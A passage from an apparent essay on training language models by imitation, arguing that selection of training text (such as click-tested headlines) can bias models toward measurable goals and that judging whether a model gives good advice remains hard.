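However, a model can still pick up a bias toward measurable goals from the way its training text was selected. Suppose a news site tests pairs of headlines, one plain and one exaggerated, and publishes whichever gets more clicks. If the exaggerated one wins 70% of the time, a model that imitates the site perfectly will exaggerate 70% of the time, even though the site's writers drafted equal numbers of each. The model's training data contains no click counts, but clicks determined which headlines were in it. Developers also need far more text than they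 can judge, which favours text that is easy to collect.

The best defence of imitation is that human text also reflects aims that nobody can measure. A novelist's choices depend on a sense of voice that no formula captures, and a model lowers its loss by learning to predict those choices. A reward has to represent such an aim explicitly or through someone's ratings, whereas a model trained on prediction can learn it from examples. Training on an easily calculated loss therefore isn't limited to aims that are easy to measure.

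The best reply is that it would be hard to tell whether a model had learned them. Changing a few words in a letter to Bob could turn good advice into bad while barely affecting the average loss. A reader can look up a year to see if it is wrong, but whether the advice served Bob well might not become clear for years, if ever. Imitation lets developers train a model without defining good advice, but they still have to judge the letters to find out whether the model gives it.
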